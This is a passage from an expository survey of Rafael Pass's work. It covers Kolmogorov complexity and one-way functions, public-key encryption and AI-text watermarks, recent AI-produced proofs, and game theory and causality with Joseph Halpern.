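*Hardness Along the Boundary* (Liu and Pass, 2025) replaced this condition with a simpler one. For strings of 1,024 bits, the task is to distinguish those with no fast program shorter than 1,023 bits from those that can be compressed a little, but not to 1,014 bits or fewer. Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if this task is hard in the worst case, but they needed an unusually strong assumption about replacing random choices with deterministic ones.

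*One-Way Functions and Boundary Hardness of Randomized Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity*, a follow-up by Liu and Pass, needs only the standard assumption of this kind, and none if the programs may make random choices. The proof reuses the function f from 2020. An inverter for f gives the wrong complexity for few strings, and Liu and Pass show how to recognize the shortest programs for those strings. Members of a small set that a computer can recognize have short descriptions, because a kind of serial number within the set identifies each one. The strings that the inverter gets wrong must therefore be quite compressible, and none lie near the boundary.

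It is still unknown whether the problem without the boundary condition would be enough. The follow-up shows, under the same standard assumption, that if this problem is hard in the worst case, it is also hard on average for errorless algorithms. Cryptography needs average-case hardness for algorithms with two-sided error, so the same gap remains.

*Cryptographic Implications of Worst-Case Hardness of Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu, Mazor and Pass, 2026) considers a version of the time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity problem with a wider gap between the strings to be told apart. It shows that if this version is hard in the worst case, then under suitable assumptions every statement in NP has a form of zero-knowledge proof. This form is weaker than the usual kind because the prover may need more than polynomial time and the guarantee covers only verifiers with a limited amount of outside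 information.

### Public keys and watermarks

One-way functions aren't known to be enough for public-key encryption, which lets two people who have never met communicate in secret. In *Kolmogorov Comes to Cryptomania* (Ball, Liu and colleagues, 2024), Pass and his coauthors linked a related task, agreeing on a secret key over an open line, to an interactive form of Kolmogorov complexity. In *On White-Box Learning and Public-Key Encryption*, Liu, Mazor and Pass then characterized public-key encryption through a problem from machine learning.

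A learner receives the code of a program that produces labeled examples and must find a way to predict the label of a new example. Public-key encryption exists if and only if this problem is hard in the worst case for instances of low computational depth. If the learner sees only the examples, the same problem characterizes one-way functions.

To build the encryption, Alice runs a randomly chosen program that outputs P and a predictor, C, and checks that C is nearly always right. She sends P to Bob. He uses it to produce an example x with label s, and sends back only x. Alice computes C(x), which almost always equals s, so they share a secret. An eavesdropper who could work out s from P and x would have solved the learning problem.

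The problem generalizes "learning with errors", in which the labels come from a linear formula with added noise. Many proposed public-key schemes rely on it. The watermarks for AI text by Mazor and colleagues rely on a closely related problem being hard even for attackers with considerably more than polynomial time. The first undetectable watermark, by Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir, needed only a one-way function, but it survived only if a long enough block of text remained unchanged.

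Mazor and colleagues also explain why no watermark can withstand deliberate changes to half the tokens when each token carries only one bit of randomness. Suppose a model writes a long string of words, each "Zero" or "One" with equal probability. An attacker can produce at least half of all possible strings by changing up to half the words. Either some of these changes remove the watermark, or the detector flags at least half of all random strings.

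### Recent AI proofs

None of the AI-produced proofs published by late November 2026 settled whether one-way functions exist. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The proofs concern the permanent, a relative of the determinant of a matrix. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial. Anthropic's lower bound grows like exp((log n)^(4/3)) and OpenAI's like exp((log n)^(5/4)), up to constants in the exponent.

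In October, OpenAI announced that its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026). Under the hypothesis, a standard logic problem called 3SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. One-way functions can exist even if the hypothesis is false, because they only require that attackers need more than polynomial time.

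P versus NP was still publicly open on November 28, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026), which quotes Aaronson as feeling that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Such a proof would not by itself prove that one-way functions exist. It would show that some problems in NP have hard instances, but those instances might be so rare that nobody could generate them at random along with their solutions, as cryptography requires.

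## Game theory with Joseph Halpern

At the end of the introduction to his June 2006 thesis, Pass suggested that his notions of knowledge could help game theorists model players with bounded rationality, whose time, memory or reasoning is limited or costly. He hoped this would also make it possible to apply game theory to cryptographic protocols. His first draft with Halpern on the subject dates from April 2007, during his first year at Cornell.

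Neither Pass nor Halpern seems to have published an account of how they began working together. Halpern had long been interested in related questions. In 1988 he used a formal theory of knowledge to analyze zero-knowledge proofs with Yoram Moses and Mark Tuttle, and in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) he criticized the Nash equilibrium for leaving out the cost of computation, among other things. He and Pass were still writing together in November 2025. Halpern died not long afterward, and Boboris paid tribute to him in *Remembering Joe Halpern* on February 27, 2026.

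### Games between programs

Suppose someone gives you a random odd number and asks whether it is prime. You win $2 for a right answer, lose $1,000 for a wrong one and get $1 if you decline to answer. Ordinary game theory treats computation as free, so you should always work out the answer, however long the number is. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, point out that most people would take the safe dollar once the computing cost more than the extra dollar they could win. (This works better as an illustration than as a real bet. Primes are so rare among very large numbers that beyond about 3,000 bits, you would do better to say "composite" without computing anything.)

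Economists had worked on such limits before. Herbert Simon drew attention to them in 1955. In 1985 Abraham Neyman modeled players as finite automata, simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. This limited what players could compute, but computing more didn't lower their payoffs. A year later Ariel Rubinstein let players choose their automaton and made their payoffs depend on how many states it had.

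Halpern and Pass let players choose any program. Running the program reduces a player's utility by an amount that depends on the input as well as the program, because the same program may finish at once on one input and run for hours on another.

In a machine game, chance gives each player i some private information, tᵢ. The player's program, Mᵢ, reads it, perhaps tosses some coins, and outputs an action, aᵢ. A complexity function assigns this run a number, cᵢ, which can stand for running time, memory, the length of the program or the trouble of switching from a familiar program to a new one. Player i's payoff is

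uᵢ(t, a, c),

where t, a and c list the information, actions and complexities of all the players. Your payoff can therefore depend on how long other people's programs take, as it does on a quiz show where the first to press the buzzer gets to answer.

The definition of a Nash equilibrium stays the same, with programs in place of strategies, but some familiar results no longer hold.

### Rock-paper-scissors without an equilibrium

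In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability one third. In a variant, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and each player then loses 1 point for using a program that always makes the same move or 2 points for using one that randomizes.

A randomizing program's expected winnings are an average of what rock, paper and scissors would each earn against the same opponent. At least one of the three must do as well as the average, and the charge for always playing it is 1 lower. So neither player randomizes in equilibrium. But if each player sticks to one move, at least one of them isn't winning and could win by switching to the move that beats the other's. The game therefore has no equilibrium, however small the extra charge for randomizing is.

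There can be no exact equilibrium even when the charge is for running time rather than randomness. Suppose the first 10,000 steps are free and each further step costs something. A program that tosses at most T fair coins produces each move with a probability of the form m/2^T, which can never equal exactly one third. But it can come very close by tossing twice and playing rock for two heads, paper for heads then tails, and scissors for tails then heads, starting again after two tails. If it gives up and plays rock after 10,000 tails, the probabilities are off by less than one part in 2^10,000. Neither player can then gain more than a minuscule amount by switching, so an approximate equilibrium still exists.

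Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium does exist if randomizing is free, for games with finitely many deterministic programs to choose among, finitely many possible inputs, and probabilities and payoffs that a computer can calculate to any accuracy. They first treat each program as a single move in an ordinary game. John Nash's theorem then guarantees an equilibrium in which players may pick their programs at random.

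A program must still carry out the random choice, and some games have equilibria only with irrational probabilities. Halpern and Pass use a theorem of Alfred Tarski to show that there is always an equilibrium whose probabilities a computer can calculate to any accuracy. To choose an option with probability 1/√2, for example, a program can read its coin tosses as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1 and stop as soon as it knows whether the number is above or below 1/√2. It stops with probability 1, but there is no fixed limit on how many tosses it may need, so the result depends on the tosses being free.

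### Cooperation when memory has a price

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In Halpern and Pass's version, both get 3 if they cooperate and −3 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets −5. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

In theory, repeating the game a fixed number of times, N, doesn't lead to cooperation. Both players should defect in the last round, since nothing comes after it. Knowing this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. In experiments, however, people often cooperate, sometimes throughout the game, and they earn much more than players who follow the theory.

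Neyman had already shown that players can cooperate in equilibrium if their automata are limited in how many states they can have. But his strategies were complicated and still needed large automata, because players had to make random moves and remember them. These strategies are therefore an unconvincing account of what people do. Halpern and Pass use tit for tat, a much simpler strategy in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

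Let a payoff in round m count for δ^m times its face value, where δ is between 0.5 and 1, and charge α for any program that uses memory. The game shows each player the other's last move, so tit for tat needs no memory. The best reply to it would be to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 2δ^N. But this requires keeping count of the rounds, and so it isn't worth the trouble if

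α ≥ 2δ^N.

With δ = 0.9 and 20 rounds, the right side is about 0.24, roughly 1 percent of the 23.7 points each player earns by cooperating throughout. With 50 rounds it is about 0.01, so almost any charge for memory is enough.

A player could also defect earlier, but this gains 2δ^k in round k and loses at least 6δ^(k+1) in the next, when the other player retaliates. The remaining possibility is a program without memory that defects at random and might happen to defect only in the last round. Such a program can't distinguish the last round from the one before, so it is at least as likely to defect too early as to defect for the first time in the last round. Halpern and Pass show that this strategy loses on average whenever δ is above 0.5 and the game has more than two rounds.

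Tit for tat is therefore an equilibrium, but so is always defecting, which needs no memory either and is still the best reply to someone who always defects. So the model explains how cooperation can last among self-interested players, but it doesn't predict that they will cooperate. It also assumes that counting the rounds lowers a player's payoff while copying the last move does not, which is plausible for people.

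Halpern and Pass apply the same approach to tennis. Mark Walker and John Wooders found in 2001 that professionals switch between serving left and right too often for their serves to be random. If randomizing well and spotting a pattern both take concentration, a server may only need to be unpredictable enough that looking for a pattern isn't worth the receiver's effort. Cryptographers apply the same standard to pseudorandom generators.

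### Replacing a mediator

A mediator is a trusted party that receives players' private information and sends back results or advice. For example, an auctioneer might open sealed bids and announce only the winner. In ordinary game theory, the "revelation principle" guarantees that whatever players can achieve in equilibrium with one mediator, they can also achieve by truthfully reporting everything they know to another.

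This fails when sending messages reduces a player's payoff. Suppose two players each hold a 1,000-bit number, and the numbers are either identical or agree in at most nine places. A player wins 1 for correctly saying which is the case, provided the player has sent at most ten bits. Each can send the first ten bits to a mediator, who tells them whether the bits match. If the numbers differ, they must differ in at least one of those ten places. Reporting the whole number would exceed the ten-bit limit with any mediator.

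Trusted mediators are hard to find, so both cryptographers and game theorists have looked for protocols to replace them. Cryptographers ask whether a malicious player could learn or influence anything that the mediator would have prevented, and answer by constructing a simulator, without considering incentives. Game theorists ask whether players who would be honest with the mediator also have an incentive to follow the protocol, but they have traditionally left out computation.

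In *Game Theory with Costly Computation*, Halpern and Pass (2008) combined cryptography and game theory in a notion they call universal implementation. A protocol universally implements a mediator if it can replace the mediator in every game, including games with costly computation. Whenever it is an equilibrium for players to give the mediator their true inputs and act on its reply, running the protocol on the same inputs must also be an equilibrium, up to a small error.

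The definition protects privacy without mentioning it. If the protocol leaked your input to a rival, the leak would hurt you in some game, and you would refuse to run the protocol there even though you would have trusted the mediator. Since the protocol has to work in every game, it can't have such a leak.

Their main theorem is that a strong form of universal implementation is equivalent to a variant of precise secure computation, which extends precise zero knowledge from proofs to any joint calculation. The strong form also requires that a player who would rather do nothing than use the mediator has no reason to join the protocol. The theorem covers cheating by groups as well as individuals. It assumes that payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and that nobody gains simply by computing more. It also assumes that the computation needed to run the protocol honestly lowers a player's payoff by the same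 amount as the computation needed to use the mediator, which is reasonable if small amounts of computation do not affect payoffs.

The proof shows why the simulator has to be precise. Suppose a player could gain by cheating in the protocol. A simulator could then produce the same outcome while dealing only with the mediator. If it took much longer than the cheater did in the same run, the extra computation might cancel the gain, and the player might still prefer to be honest with the mediator. A precise simulator takes about as long as the cheater in each run, so the player would also gain by cheating with the mediator, and honesty wouldn't have been an equilibrium there.

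"About as long" allows the simulator to take somewhat longer than the cheater. If it can take twice as long, the theorem requires that honesty with the mediator would remain an equilibrium even if computers became twice as fast.

For the other direction, suppose that no precise simulator exists for some attack on the protocol. Then some test can distinguish what the attacker sees from anything a simulator could produce with a similar amount of computation. Halpern and Pass turn this test into a game by rewarding players who pass it. They set the payoffs so that doing nothing is the best choice with the mediator. With the protocol, the attack passes the test more often and becomes worthwhile, so the protocol isn't a strong universal implementation.

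As a result, game theorists can use existing protocols for secure computation to replace mediators, and cryptographers can define security using little more than the Nash equilibrium. Limits on what secure protocols can do also apply in game theory.

In this variant, however, the simulator's output only has to pass one test chosen in advance, so the definition no longer guarantees that players can deny having taken part. Such deniability was one of Pass's original reasons for wanting precision. Universal implementation preserves the equilibria that players had with the mediator, but it doesn't prevent new ones from appearing.

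The theorem implies that if a protocol must work in every game, assuming that players are rational rather than malicious makes it no easier to design. Halpern and Pass argue that protocols rarely need to work in every game, and that designers can often do better by making reasonable assumptions about what players want.

For example, suppose players can punish a cheater, perhaps by refusing to deal with them again. If honest play is worth β, a punished player gets α and the most that anyone can win is 1, then a protocol only needs to catch cheaters with probability

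(1 − β)/(1 − α).

If an honest player's payoff is 0.9 and a punished cheater's is 0, catching one cheater in ten is enough to deter cheating. Punishment also helps with fairness. For many calculations, no two-party protocol can stop one player from getting the answer and quitting before the other gets it. If the player left without an answer can punish the one who quit, there is no longer an incentive to quit.

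### Objections and a possible experiment

In a machine game, a player's payoff takes into account the complexity of running a program but not the effort of finding the best one. Players are also assumed to know how complex every program is. Halpern and Pass think these assumptions are appropriate when people have enough experience of a game, and they note that the complexity function can include the effort of searching. They also sketch a model in which players start with a few programs they understand, one of which involves "thinking" and may produce more programs to choose from. But this model would require a new account of the best decision for someone who hasn't worked out the probabilities.

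*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on the dangers of advanced AI, takes up this difficulty and cites Halpern and Pass among those who still have agents use probabilities for the results of unfinished computations. The laws of probability require logically equivalent statements to have equal probabilities, but finding out that two statements are equivalent can take a great deal of computation. An agent that stops early therefore can't be expected to obey those laws. Halpern and Pass concede much of this, acknowledging that calculating such probabilities may itself take a lot of computation.

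*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) offers a different way to deal with limited computation, though it doesn't discuss machine games. Its agent faces a long series of decisions and keeps testing efficient rules that come with predictions of high rewards, following those that earn what was predicted. For example, if the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure 0.6 and the value of a distant binary digit of π, and can't predict the digits better than chance, it learns to take the 0.6. The agent doesn't need to know the best rule at the start. However, the theory only guarantees good decisions in the long run, while a machine game can model a single decision.

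The other main worry is that machine games can explain almost any behavior. Halpern and Pass themselves show that any strategies a computer can carry out form an equilibrium if the penalties for using the alternatives are large enough. They reply that people do stick with strategies they know aren't the best because changing is too much trouble. That suggests such penalties are realistic, but if a theorist can choose them after seeing the behavior, the theory still hasn't predicted anything.

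Their proposed experiment would address this better. It would show players of the repeated prisoner's dilemma a counter with the number of rounds remaining. In the model, the counter removes the cost of keeping track, so tit for tat is no longer an equilibrium. If people then defected more toward the end, this would suggest that remembering the round had been costly. If they cooperated just as much, the cost of counting rounds would be a poor explanation for their cooperation.

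### Later joint work

Halpern and Pass applied the same ideas to individual decisions in 2010. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) reviews this work alongside the approach that limits an agent's computation without reducing its utility for computing.

One of its aims is to explain why first impressions matter so much. Suppose you have to guess whether a hidden bit is 0 or 1, and each clue you read is right 70 percent of the time. You get 1 point for a right guess and lose 0.02 points for each clue you read. Five clues give you about an 84 percent chance of being right and seven about 87 percent, so the last two add less to your expected score than the 0.04 points they take away. If you have to decide in advance how many to read, the best plan is to read five and ignore the rest, even if later clues would have changed your mind.

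The 2010 work also puts a value on information that only saves computation. For example, a secret worth $1 million might be in a safe with a 40-digit binary combination. The first 20 digits reveal nothing about the secret, so they are worthless by the standard definition. But most people would pay for them, because they reduce the number of combinations to try from about a trillion to about a million.

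*Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (Halpern and Pass, 2018) considers players who can change their minds partway through a computation. A sequential equilibrium requires a strategy to remain the best choice at every point in the game, including points the players never expect to reach. In a machine game, what a player remembers depends on the state of their program, so a player whose payoff falls when they use more memory can rationally choose to forget. In ordinary games with forgetful players, the best plan to commit to at the start may differ from what players would choose if they could reconsider at each step. Halpern and Pass prove that in machine games these are the same, under natural assumptions about how computation affects payoffs.

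In their 2025 paper, Pass and Halpern turn from computation in games to what it means for one event to cause another. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits first and breaks it, her throw is clearly the cause, even though Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later. Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl had dealt with such cases using causal models, which describe with equations how events depend on one another.

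In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) take the central idea out of that setting. Roughly, A is a cause of B if both happened and there is some true fact C such that, if A had not happened and C had still been true, B would not have happened. A must also contain nothing unnecessary. In the example, C is the fact that Billy's rock never hit the intact bottle. If Suzy had not thrown and C had still been true, the bottle would have survived. The same argument doesn't make Billy's throw a cause, because it would need Suzy's rock to have missed, which isn't true.

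This definition works in any theory that specifies what would have happened if things had been different. It agrees with the earlier definition on the simple statements that causal models can handle, but it also covers causes of the form "either this or that" and causes that involve beliefs, as when Alice gets vaccinated because she thinks the vaccine works. It also allows reasoning backward in time, such as inferring that if the lawn had been wet this morning, it would have rained overnight. Causal models normally rule this out because changing an event in them affects only what depends on it.
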